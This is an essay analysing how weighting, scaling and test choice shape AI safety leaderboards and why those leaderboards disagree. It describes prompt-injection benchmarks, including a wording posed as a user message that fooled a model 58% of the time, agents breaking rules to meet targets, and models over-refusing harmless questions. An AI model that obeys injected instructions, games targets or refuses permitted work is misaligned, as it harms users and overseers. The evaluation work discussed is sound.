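Suppose a leaderboard averages a refusal test and an honesty test. Models A, B and C score 90, 92 and 94 on refusal, and 80, 60 and 40 on honesty. Their averages are 85, 76 and 67, which puts them in the same order as their honesty scores and the reverse order of their refusal scores. Refusal has half the stated weight, but removing it would not change the ranking.

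When tests overlap, the trait they share can count for more than the stated weights suggest. Suppose model X scores 80 on a jailbreak test and 50 on a privacy test, while model Y scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, Y leads by 70 to 65. The publisher then adds a second jailbreak test, on which both models repeat their scores from the first. Jailbreak resistance now has two-thirds of the weight, because two of the three equally weighted tests measure it, and X leads by 70 to 66.7.

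A standard formula for the effective weight of test $j$ comes from psychometrics:

$$e_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_j x_j,\, A)}{\operatorname{Var}(A)}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the nominal weight, $x_j$ the models' scores on the test and $A$ the aggregate score. The covariance in the numerator measures how much the test's contribution rises and falls with the aggregate across models, and the denominator is the variance of the aggregate. The effective weights always add up to 1.

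Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give the example of a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, with a third of the weight on each. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of either of the others, publications have an effective weight of 78%. The dean can correct this by converting all three to z-scores. But if good teachers also tend to be good administrators, with a correlation of 0.7, the effective weight of publications drops to 23% and the other two get 39% each, so researchers could fairly complain even though the stated weights are still equal.

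The same formula works on the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, which gives each of its six tests a weight of 16.7%. The next table covers the seven models with complete results.

| Test | Range of results | Nominal weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 42.3–100.0 | 16.7% | 30% |
| Attacks on agents | 41.5–90.9 | 16.7% | 23% |
| Overconfidence | 28.1–80.5 | 16.7% | 22% |
| Lying (MASK) | 9.9–58.6 | 16.7% | 19% |
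| Deception (Machiavelli) | 52.0–66.1 | 16.7% | 4% |
| Wanton harm (TextQuests) | 3.9–26.2 | 16.7% | 1% |

The two tests based on text games have a third of the nominal weight but less than 6% of the effective weight. Machiavelli has little influence because all the models get similar results on it. A test's effective weight also depends on how closely its results match those of the other tests. Results for lying are more spread out than those for overconfidence (standard deviations of 18.5 and 15.3), but overconfidence has the larger effective weight because models that do badly on it tend to do badly on the rest of the index.

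An effective weight describes the whole table and can be a poor guide to a single model. TextQuests barely affects the overall order, but Grok's unusually good result there makes its average 3 points lower than a typical result would. The percentages would also change if the center added more models. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns against this kind of analysis when the sample is small relative to the number of indicators, and this table has only seven models for six tests.

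A publisher's choice of scale changes the effective weights even if the nominal ones stay the same. The OECD points out that min-max scaling spreads out results that lie close together and so increases their effect on the total. On the Risk Index, it would raise Machiavelli's effective weight from 4% to 16%, mostly because of Mistral's score of 66.1.

Paruolo and colleagues object that effective weights can be negative, which makes them hard to read as shares. In the earlier example, the formula gives −11% for refusal and 111% for honesty. Paruolo and colleagues prefer the *main effect*, the proportion by which the variance of the overall score would fall, on average, if one component were held fixed. Each main effect is between 0 and 1, but their sum can exceed 1 when components overlap.

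They compared main effects with stated weights in several well-known indices. In the 2008 *Times Higher Education* university ranking, recruiters' opinions had a stated weight of 10% and a main effect of 0.54, while the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20% and a main effect of 0.20. The component with half the stated weight therefore had more than twice the influence. In most of the cases they studied, the correlations between components meant that no set of non-negative weights could have produced the stated importance.

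The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* advises publishers to consider reducing the weights of tests that overlap. Whether they do so should depend on why the tests overlap. Two jailbreak tests with nearly identical prompts measure one weakness twice, so halving their weights is sensible. Virology and overconfidence have a correlation of 0.74 across the seven models, but a model that helps with dangerous virology and is overconfident about exam answers has two separate faults. Reducing the weight of each because they are correlated would understate how bad the model is.

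### Inside the AI Safety Index

In the Future of Life Institute's index of companies, weights apply to indicators and reviewers within each domain, and to domains within the overall score. The institute fixes only the domain weights. The overall score is the plain mean of six domain scores, so each domain has a nominal weight of 16.7%.

The domains contain different numbers of indicators. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, the shares of the overall score would be as follows.

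| Domain | Indicators | Share of overall score per indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 1/36 (2.8%) |
| Current harms | 9 | 1/54 (1.9%) |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Existential safety | 4 | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Information sharing | 10 | 1/60 (1.7%) |

Some of the resulting weights are odd. The four benchmark suites, the index's main evidence of how models behave, would together make up 7.4% of a company's score. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and those three would make up 12.5%. HELM Safety would count for barely more than whether the company returned the institute's own survey.

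But reviewers don't have to weigh indicators equally. The Future of Life Institute sets no fixed weights within a domain and lets each expert emphasise what they consider most critical. Not every reviewer grades every domain, and a domain's score is the average of the grades from those who did, so each reviewer counts twice as much in a domain with three reviewers as in one with six. A reviewer whose grades range from A to F also does more to separate the companies than one who gives every company a C or a D, for the same reason that honesty outweighed refusal in the first example.

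There is a good case for this freedom, because the indicators differ too much for one formula to suit every company, and nobody can list in advance every way a company might do harm. Grok and Gemini have the same average on HELM Safety, but xAI got an F for current harms and Google DeepMind got a C, largely because people had used Grok to make sexual images. With equal weights, the indicator for major incidents would have counted for a ninth of the domain, which would have limited how far reports of those images could lower the grade. Most people would probably agree with the panel that the reports deserved more weight.

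Reviewers may count an indicator for one company and ignore it for another. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral have also sought defence partnerships. Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence on whistleblowing. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there either. The institute acknowledges an "inherent tension" between experts' discretion and consistency across panelists and domains. Since it keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't work out how much any indicator counted.

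One compromise is to keep the expert judgement but collect it before the grading. Paruolo and colleagues describe "budget allocation", in which each expert divides, say, 100 tokens among the indicators. The institute could publish the average allocation and let reviewers depart from it with a written reason. Reviewers would lose some flexibility, but readers could see when a company had been graded with different weights.

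Although the weights between domains are fixed, a domain's influence on the ranking also depends on how much its grades vary. Six of the nine companies have an F for existential safety and none has more than a D+, so the domain does little to separate them. If each letter is replaced by its grade-point value, governance has an effective weight of about 20% and existential safety about 11%. That is the lowest of the six domains, even though the Future of Life Institute singles out existential safety as a pressing need that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address.

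### When weights can't change the order

Some comparisons come out the same whatever the weights. If companies A and B have scores $a_j$ and $b_j$ in domain $j$, the difference between their overall scores is

$$A - B = \sum_j w_j (a_j - b_j).$$

If A scores at least as well as B in every domain, no term in the sum is negative, so no choice of weights can put B ahead. A then *dominates* B. If each company leads in at least one domain, some weights put A ahead and others put B ahead.

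| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
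| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

By these letter grades, Anthropic dominates OpenAI, OpenAI dominates Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind dominates Meta. The order of these four therefore doesn't depend on the weights, and Mistral comes last under any weighting. In 31 of the 36 pairs of companies, one dominates the other.

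However, two companies with the same letter grade can have different scores. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI leads on risk assessment, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have a C+. OpenAI would therefore come first if risk assessment had all the weight. But two C+ scores can differ by at most about 0.4. If the other five domains had equal weights, risk assessment would have to make up more than half of the total for OpenAI to pass Anthropic, and few people would give it that much.

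Meta's fourth place is less secure. Z.ai and Alibaba each have a C- for current harms and Meta has a D-, so both would overtake Meta if that domain had enough weight. If the other domains were weighted equally, current harms would need between 38% and 49% of the total weight, depending on the exact scores behind the letter grades. That is more than double its present share, but someone choosing a chatbot for the public might well give it that much weight.

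Letter grades can hide differences that affect the ranking. Alibaba has the same grade as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in governance, yet Z.ai has the higher overall score, 0.88 to 0.87. Z.ai must therefore be slightly ahead in at least one domain where their grades match. With a gap of 0.01, a small change in the weights could reverse the order. xAI beats both companies on risk assessment and safety frameworks but is far behind them on current harms. If current harms were dropped, xAI would move from seventh place to fifth, based on the letter values.

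### Testing a ranking with other weights

A publisher can test how much a ranking depends on its weights by recalculating it with many other sets of weights. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, did this for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average score on six capability benchmarks. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the leader changed.

The leader changes more often as the weights move further from equal. It changes in 12% of trials when the weights stay close to equal, and in 19% when they vary moderately, with a weight typically within about 7 percentage points of the equal share of 16.7%. When every possible set of weights is equally likely, the leader changes in 38% of trials, and 23 different models reach the top. When a few benchmarks usually get nearly all the weight, it changes in 63%. The leader under equal weights ranks 441st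 on the mathematics benchmark.

Much of this comes from overlap between benchmarks. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, so the leaderboard counts roughly the same ability twice. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the new order had a Kendall's tau of 0.946 with the old one, but the leader fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. They also tried every set of four benchmarks. The best set's ranking had a tau of 0.943 with the full ranking, and the worst set's had a tau of 0.764.

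They conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. This is plausible, but their figures don't quite establish it, because they measure the effect of weights by changes of leader and the effect of dropping benchmarks mainly by tau. Dropping a benchmark also amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so the two choices differ only in degree. Someone reading a safety board would do better to look at the list of tests before worrying about whether one of them should count for 15% or 20%.

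Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, found a much more stable ranking. They compare eleven methods for stopping an image generator from producing unsafe pictures. Each method gets a score for safety ($S$), for following the prompt ($P$), for image quality ($Q$) and for robustness ($R$), which is how well safety survives when someone retrains the model on harmless pictures. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which punishes a single bad result heavily:

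$$\text{SPQR} = \frac{4}{\sum_j \lambda_j / x_j}.$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$th of the four scores and $\lambda_j$ is its weight. Each weight is 1 by default, but users can change the weights to suit their priorities. Alam and colleagues tried nine variants of the formula and compared each new ranking with the default using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders. The correlation was never below 0.964, and the top three methods stayed in the top three.

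Only three of the nine variants change the weights, while the others change the scaling or how the formula computes robustness. Doubling the weight of safety or of robustness left the order unchanged. Tripling the weight of robustness gave a correlation of 0.991, because two neighbours among the eleven methods swapped places. The scores reported by Alam and colleagues show that these were SalUn and MACE, in the middle of the table, which contradicts their statement that the only reordering was at the bottom and came from changes in scaling.

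Doubling the weight of safety changes nothing because the methods' safety scores are all between 0.88 and 1.00. Robustness scores run from 0.15 to 0.98 and have far more influence, so safety has almost no effective weight in this benchmark of safety methods. If safety had all the weight, the overall winner, RECE, would come sixth, and EraseDiff would rise from last to fifth.

The two studies don't really conflict. Sha and Zhao compared thousands of models, many of them nearly tied at the top, and used random weights on all six benchmarks. Alam and colleagues compared eleven methods, some far apart, and tried three moderate changes in weights, none of which increased the weight of image quality or of following the prompt. RECE also does at least as well as its nearest rival, UCE, on every measure except following the prompt, where UCE leads by 0.004. The studies also measure different things,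 and a correlation for the whole ranking can stay very high even when the top two entries swap places. A safety leaderboard with eight models should be stable where one model is better on nearly every test, and unstable where close rivals have different strengths.

### Weighing by severity

Equal weights also treat every kind of failure as equally bad. *Severity weighting* multiplies each failure by an estimate of the harm it does. If users make $n_j$ requests of type $j$, the model fails on a share $p_j$ of them, and each failure does harm $s_j$, the expected harm is

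$$H = \sum_j n_j\, p_j\, s_j.$$

Suppose users ask for insults and for help with a weapon equally often. Model A complies with 10% of requests for insults and 0.1% of requests for help with a weapon, while model B complies with 2% and 1%. B looks safer on a plain average, at 1.5% against A's 5.05%. But A is safer if help with a weapon does more than about nine times as much harm as an insult. Hardly anyone would put the ratio below nine, so ranking these two models doesn't require an exact figure.

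Usually the frequencies matter too. If requests for insults are 100 times as common, the ratio has to exceed about 890 before A is safer, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it does. Severity weights also make the score depend heavily on the few items with the largest weights. Those are the catastrophes, which have the least data and are the hardest to weight. Still, equal weights set the ratio at one, which is surely worse than a rough guess.

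### Whose weights?

Harm also depends on who is using the model and for what. Suppose a school, a bank and a biosecurity agency use the Risk Index. The school wants a tutor that doesn't lie or bluff, so it gives half the weight to lying and half to overconfidence. The bank wants an agent to handle customers' email, so it gives 80% to attacks on agents and 20% to lying. The agency gives 80% to virology and 20% to attacks. These weights are invented, but the results are published, and lower scores are safer.

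| Model | School | Bank | Biosecurity agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.6 (1st) | 39.0 (2nd) | 42.7 (1st) |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.9 (2nd) | 35.2 (1st) | 75.5 (3rd) |
| GLM 5.1 | 37.2 (3rd) | 63.8 (3rd) | 93.9 (5th) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.9 (4th) | 79.2 (5th) | 98.2 (joint 6th) |
| Grok 4.3 | 45.4 (5th) | 81.7 (6th) | 53.1 (2nd) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.1 (6th) | 65.2 (4th) | 93.2 (4th) |
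| Mistral Large | 69.6 (7th) | 84.4 (7th) | 98.2 (joint 6th) |

Grok ranks second for the agency and second to last for the bank. Neither is mistaken, because they face different dangers, and a single published ranking can't suit both. Some rankings outside AI, such as the OECD's Better Life Index for countries, let readers set the weights. A safety leaderboard could do the same with sliders, and readers of the Risk Index can already reweight the results in a spreadsheet because the component results are public.

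Whatever weights a reader chooses, only Opus, GPT-5.5 or Grok can come first among the seven models. GPT-5.5 dominates DeepSeek, meaning it scores at least as well on every measure, and Grok dominates Mistral. No single model dominates GLM or Gemini, but under every weighting at least one of the top three beats each of them.

Someone who already knows the results can choose weights that make a particular model win. With 90% on virology and 10% on wanton harm, Grok comes first with 39.90 to Opus's 40.15. Those weights sound reasonable for a biosecurity agency, and a salesman could present them that way. Buyers should therefore settle their weights before looking at the scores.

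They should also check that the tests cover what worries them. A school probably cares a good deal about sexual content and bullying, but the Risk Index tests for neither, so no choice of weights can make the score reflect them.

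## When leaderboards disagree

Changing the weights can reorder the models on one leaderboard, but a second leaderboard may rank them differently whatever the weights. Qwen3.6-max-preview leads HELM Safety, GLM 5.1 leads AIR-Bench, and Claude Opus 4.7 leads both TrustLLM and the Risk Index. How much this disagreement should worry a reader depends on whether safety is one property that every leaderboard measures with some error, or several properties, where a model can have one without the others.

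### One property or several

On the one-property view, model $i$'s score on board $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = \theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\theta_i$ is how safe the model is and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the board's error. Boards should then disagree mostly about models that are nearly equal in safety, and the disagreement should shrink as tests get longer. The best response is to average as many boards as possible.

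On the other view, resisting attackers, telling the truth and answering harmless questions are separate properties, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. If so, boards that test different properties would rank models in different orders, even when the models' scores are far apart and the tests are very long. Two tests of the same property would also agree more than tests of different ones. Averaging the boards would hide how a model does on each property, which is what a buyer most needs to know.

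Agreement between leaderboards isn't enough to show that they measure the same property. A company that takes care over jailbreaks probably takes care over privacy too, so its models may score well on both. If the tests are bad, leaderboards can also disagree even when they are meant to measure the same property.

### Eight models on four boards

The next table ranks the eight models by the aggregate scores that the Future of Life Institute reprints. Tied models each get the average of the places they occupy.

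| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Risk Index | Total of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.6-max-preview | 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 11.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 14.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

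The average total is 18, and the squared distances from it add up to 491. The formula for Kendall's W given earlier puts agreement at 0.73. That formula slightly understates agreement when models tie, so statisticians subtract a correction from the denominator:

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n) - m\sum (t^3 - t)}.$$

The sum covers every group of $t$ tied models on every board. With the correction, W is 0.75. Four boards that ordered the models at random would average 0.25 and reach 0.75 less than 1% of the time, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the agreement among these boards.

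Much of the agreement comes from the top and bottom of the table. To compare sets of different sizes, it helps to convert W into the average correlation between two boards, which is 0 for random orders and 1 for identical ones:

$$\bar r = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}.$$

| Models included | W | Average correlation between boards |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Without Mistral | 0.62 | 0.49 |
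| Without Mistral, Opus and GPT-5.5 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Dropping the models on which the boards agree was bound to lower W, so the lower value in the last row is no reason to dismiss the first row. But it does show where the boards agree. Their rankings give a buyer good reason to prefer Opus or GPT-5.5 to Mistral, but are a poor basis for choosing among Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek.

The doubtful numbers in these tables have little effect on W. Dropping HELM Safety's discrimination test, on which several models have implausibly low scores, and replacing AIR-Bench's published average with a simple mean of its four risk groups lowers W only to 0.69. But GLM would then rank last on HELM Safety and first on AIR-Bench, the other Stanford board.

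Of the six pairs of boards, HELM Safety and AIR-Bench agree least, even though both come from the same Stanford research center and consist largely of harmful requests. Kendall's tau between them, adjusted for ties, is only 0.38, while the other five pairs are between 0.44 and 0.63. Most of the disagreement comes from GLM, and without it the tau rises to 0.67.

The scores of GLM and Grok are hard to reconcile with the view that the leaderboards all measure one property, because models far apart on one board shouldn't swap places on another. GLM beats Grok by 0.94 to 0.77 on AIR-Bench, a gap far too large to be luck over 5,694 prompts. But Grok beats GLM by 0.87 to 0.81 on HELM Safety and by 47.1 to 54.5 on the Risk Index, where lower is safer.

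Rankings differ even more between the tests within each board. TrustLLM scores models on truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness. Mistral is second on truthfulness and last on the other five. Gemini is first on fairness, joint first on safety and last on truthfulness. The average correlation is about 0.28 between TrustLLM's six dimensions and about 0.33 between the six tests in the Risk Index. Aggregate scores agree more than scores on individual tests partly because averaging cancels out the peculiarities of each test, which would happen whichever view is correct.

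In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues tested five language models on standard safety benchmarks and then attacked them. Most did well at refusing plainly harmful requests. Under attack, the worst-case safe rate was 82% for GPT-5.2 but 12% for ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 and 4% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Recognising a harmful request and continuing to refuse it under attack therefore look like different abilities, though a model can have both, since GPT-5.2 came first in both kinds of test.

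### Twelve models on four agent tests

The best-known evidence that safety tests disagree almost completely comes from Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They ran twelve models on four tests of agents:

- AgentHarm asks the agent to carry out harmful tasks, such as fraud, that take several steps. Each model got 50 tasks.
- AgentDojo hides hostile instructions in emails, web pages and other material that the agent reads while working for its user. Each model got 50 cases in each of up to five simulated workplaces.
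- InjecAgent also hides hostile instructions in what the agent reads, but in simpler settings. Each model got 50 cases.
- ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target that it can meet more easily by breaking rules. It has 40 scenarios in two versions each.

Li and colleagues report every result as a rate of unsafe behavior, so a higher number is worse. The table adds a column with the AgentDojo results subtracted from 1.

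| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo, as published | AgentDojo, reversed | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
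| Minimax M2.7 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

The paper reports a W of 0.10 with a p-value of 0.94, meaning about 94% of random orderings would agree at least this well. It concludes that the choice of benchmark can lead to contradictory findings about safety, and that the four tests appear to measure independent dimensions. Grok is the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 are among the safest on AgentHarm, but every attack on AgentDojo succeeds against them.

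The result has weaknesses. W covers only the eleven models with complete data, because access limits stopped Llama from finishing AgentHarm. InjecAgent adds almost nothing to the comparison, because ten of the eleven models tie at zero and Grok differs from them by one successful attack out of 50. One of AgentDojo's five workplaces has complete results for only five models. GPT-5.4 judged AgentHarm, where it also has the joint best score. ODCV-Bench, by contrast, uses a panel of judges and excludes each judge's verdict on itself.

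### Which way does AgentDojo's score run?

A more serious problem is that the AgentDojo column may be inverted. Li and colleagues describe it as the attack success rate, calculated as "1—security". That is correct if "security" is the share of attacks that fail, but if it is the share that succeed, subtracting it from 1 makes the safest models look the most dangerous.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "security" in the second sense. It pairs each attack with a "security function" that checks whether the attacker has achieved the goal, so a positive result means a successful attack. Invariant Labs, the company where several of AgentDojo's creators work, likewise explains security as whether an attacker can achieve their goal.

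Li and colleagues probably used a later version, however, because they name a workplace called "workspace plus", which the US AI Safety Institute added. That workplace also appears in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a port of the benchmark in a public collection of test code. The port's documentation defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but then contradicts this by labeling the same measure "targeted attack success rate". The program that computes the score would show which description is right.

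The results themselves strongly suggest a reversal:

- A success rate of 100% would be extraordinary. Debenedetti and colleagues got 48% against GPT-4o, the most vulnerable of their ten models, and never once got it to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details. Inspect Evals reports 31% against GPT-4o and 8.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the only attack it includes. Newer models from the same developers would have to be far easier to fool.
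- GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every attack on InjecAgent, which also tests hidden instructions.
- The Risk Index's test of attacks on agents has the opposite order. Grok 4.3's result there is about twice as bad as those of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Most of these are later versions than the ones Li and colleagues tested, but it would be odd for several companies to trade places between versions.

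Li and colleagues anticipated some of these doubts, arguing that the three models with a score of 1.00 are highly capable agents that follow all instructions, including injected ones. Debenedetti and colleagues provide some support for this, having found that weaker models often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. But capable models in the original study varied widely in how vulnerable they were to attacks. Claude 3 Opus completed almost as many ordinary tasks as GPT-4o (67% against 69%), yet attacks on it succeeded only 11% of the time.

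They also point out that AgentDojo ranks the models similarly in four of its five workplaces, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. This shows that the ranking doesn't come from one workplace alone, but not which end of it is safe, since reversing the ranking in every workplace would leave those correlations unchanged.

Reversing the AgentDojo column would overturn the study's main result. The published table, which rounds to two decimal places, gives a W of 0.15, or 0.19 with the correction for ties. With AgentDojo reversed, W rises to 0.45, or 0.56 corrected, and random orderings would reach 0.56 less than 2% of the time. The study's strongest pairwise correlation, −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, would become +0.53.

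Even with a reversal, the study wouldn't be good evidence for a single property. Grok would be the least safe of the eleven models on every test, and much of the agreement would come from that. The other ten models tie on InjecAgent, and their W on the three remaining tests is 0.48, when chance alone would give 0.33. The tests would agree about an extreme model and much less about the rest, as the four boards do.

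The column is probably reversed, though only the scoring code or the original logs could confirm it. Until someone checks, the W of 0.10 is not proof that safety tests are unrelated.

### Refusing too much

GLM's first place on AIR-Bench may reflect something other than safety. Refusing more requests can never lower a model's score on AIR-Bench, and GLM scores lowest of the eight models on XSTest, where refusing harmless questions lowers the score.

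XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe ones. A model that refused all 450 would be right only about the unsafe ones and score 0.44, so GLM's 0.46 is close to the score for refusing everything. If AIR-Bench and XSTest counted equally, GLM would fall from first to seventh of the eight models, and GPT-5.5 would lead.

GPT-5.5's scores of 0.93 on AIR-Bench and 0.94 on XSTest also show that a model can refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. XSTest isn't enough on its own, since Mistral also scores 0.94 on it but refuses only 40% of the prompts on AIR-Bench.

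But over-refusal is hard to reconcile with GLM's low score on SimpleSafetyTests and its 0.80 on HarmBench. It also doesn't explain GLM's place on HELM Safety, because leaving out XSTest would raise GLM's average from 0.81 to 0.90 but move it only from sixth to fifth.

Empty or malformed answers might also explain GLM's scores. AIR-Bench might count a blank reply as a refusal, and XSTest would count it as a failure to help. But this explanation also fits poorly with the SimpleSafetyTests result, because a blank reply to a harmful request does no harm and should score well. If the judge models marked blanks down, GLM's 0.99 on AnthropicRedTeam would be hard to explain. GLM's perfect score on the multiple-choice test also shows that it can follow at least one required format.

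So neither explanation fits all the scores unless the judges treated similar replies differently from test to test. Counting the blank replies in the transcripts would be an easy first check. For now, GLM's first place is weak evidence that it is the safest of the eight models, and its XSTest score is weak evidence that it would refuse half of a customer's harmless questions.

Agents have an equivalent of over-refusal, which is to fail at the user's own task. Debenedetti and colleagues tried several defences on GPT-4o:

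| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 69% |
| A detector that looks for hostile instructions | 8% | 41% |
| A filter that limits the agent to tools the task needs | 7% | 73% |

(Their main results give 48% for the undefended model, a difference they don't explain.) A board that reported only attack success would rate the detector and the tool filter about equally, though the detector stops the agent from completing more than a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise do. Most boards for agents would not show this loss, since 24 of the 40 agent safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed measure only safety.

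Ranking systems' safety by how often they refuse can put them in the wrong order. Ma and colleagues found that the image generator Seedream 4.5 refused more often than Nano Banana Pro, but its worst-case safe rate under attack was 20%, compared with 54% for Nano Banana Pro. When Seedream's filters failed, it tended to produce highly toxic images, while Nano Banana Pro often altered a prompt to make the image safer.

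### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have had the same difficulty with ratings of corporate sustainability. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six such ratings and found an average correlation of only 0.54. They traced the differences to three sources: raters covered different topics (*scope* divergence), assessed the same topic in different ways (*measurement* divergence), and disagreed about how much a topic matters (*weight* divergence).

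For two boards that score the same model on a common scale, the decomposition looks like this. Let board A give the model scores $a_j$ with weights $w_j$, and board B give it scores $b_j$ with weights $v_j$. For topics that both boards cover, let $u_j$ be a compromise weight, such as the average of $w_j$ and $v_j$. Then

$$A - B = \underbrace{\sum_{\text{only A}} w_j a_j - \sum_{\text{only B}} v_j b_j}_{\text{scope}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{shared}} u_j (a_j - b_j)}_{\text{measurement}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{shared}} \big[(w_j - u_j)a_j - (v_j - u_j)b_j\big]}_{\text{weight}}.$$

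For the sustainability ratings, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The full calculation for AI safety boards would require sorting all their tests into a common list of topics, and nobody appears to have done it. But the published scores allow some rough checks.

Weighting seems to matter least here too. GLM is first or joint first in all four of AIR-Bench's risk groups, so no weighting of the groups could put another model ahead of it. As the previous section showed, no weighting of the Risk Index's tests could put GLM first. The two boards would therefore rank GLM differently under any choice of weights.

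The boards differ in scope. The Risk Index covers virology, lying and overconfidence, which AIR-Bench doesn't score as such, while AIR-Bench covers defamation and surveillance. Tests that sound similar can also measure different things. Mistral is second on truthfulness in TrustLLM but worst of the eight on MASK, the Risk Index's test of lying. MASK measures whether a model sticks to what it believes under pressure. It doesn't measure accuracy, as the Future of Life Institute notes, so a model that knows many facts can still score badly by lying about them.

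Even tests of the same topic agree only weakly. HarmBench, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM's safety dimension all deal largely with whether a model goes along with harmful requests, but GPT-5.5 is joint first on HarmBench, second on AIR-Bench and joint sixth in TrustLLM's safety dimension. Across the eight models, the average correlation between the three tests is about 0.39, only slightly higher than the 0.33 between the Risk Index's six very different tests. Without Mistral, the average for the three drops to 0.07. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and the three tests don't cover exactly the same ground, but the result suggests that scope isn't the main problem and that measurement is a large source of disagreement.

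The AgentDojo experiments show how much the wording of a hidden instruction can affect its success rate. Debenedetti and colleagues compared four wordings on the same model and the same kinds of task. Three succeeded less than 6% of the time. The fourth, which was presented as an important message from the user and addressed the model by name, succeeded 58% of the time. Two leaderboards that test resistance to hidden instructions could therefore report rates ten times apart because their testers worded the instructions differently.

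Li and colleagues describe several other choices that can have this effect. Testers may simulate the agent's tools with a language model or let the agent use real ones in an isolated computer. They may count a failure when the agent takes one forbidden step, or only when it completes the harmful task. On one benchmark with simulated tools, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. On another benchmark, which used real tools, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of vulnerable tasks. The benchmarks also used different tasks and models, so the realism of the tools accounts for only part of that gap, perhaps a small one.

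Measurement seems to be the largest source of disagreement between AI safety boards, followed closely by scope. This makes it hard to tell whether safety is one property or several. Reversals like GLM's are hard to explain if it is only one, but if tests of the same property barely agree with each other, we can't learn much from them about how that property relates to others. Better tests of the same few topics would help more than another board with a new mix of topics.

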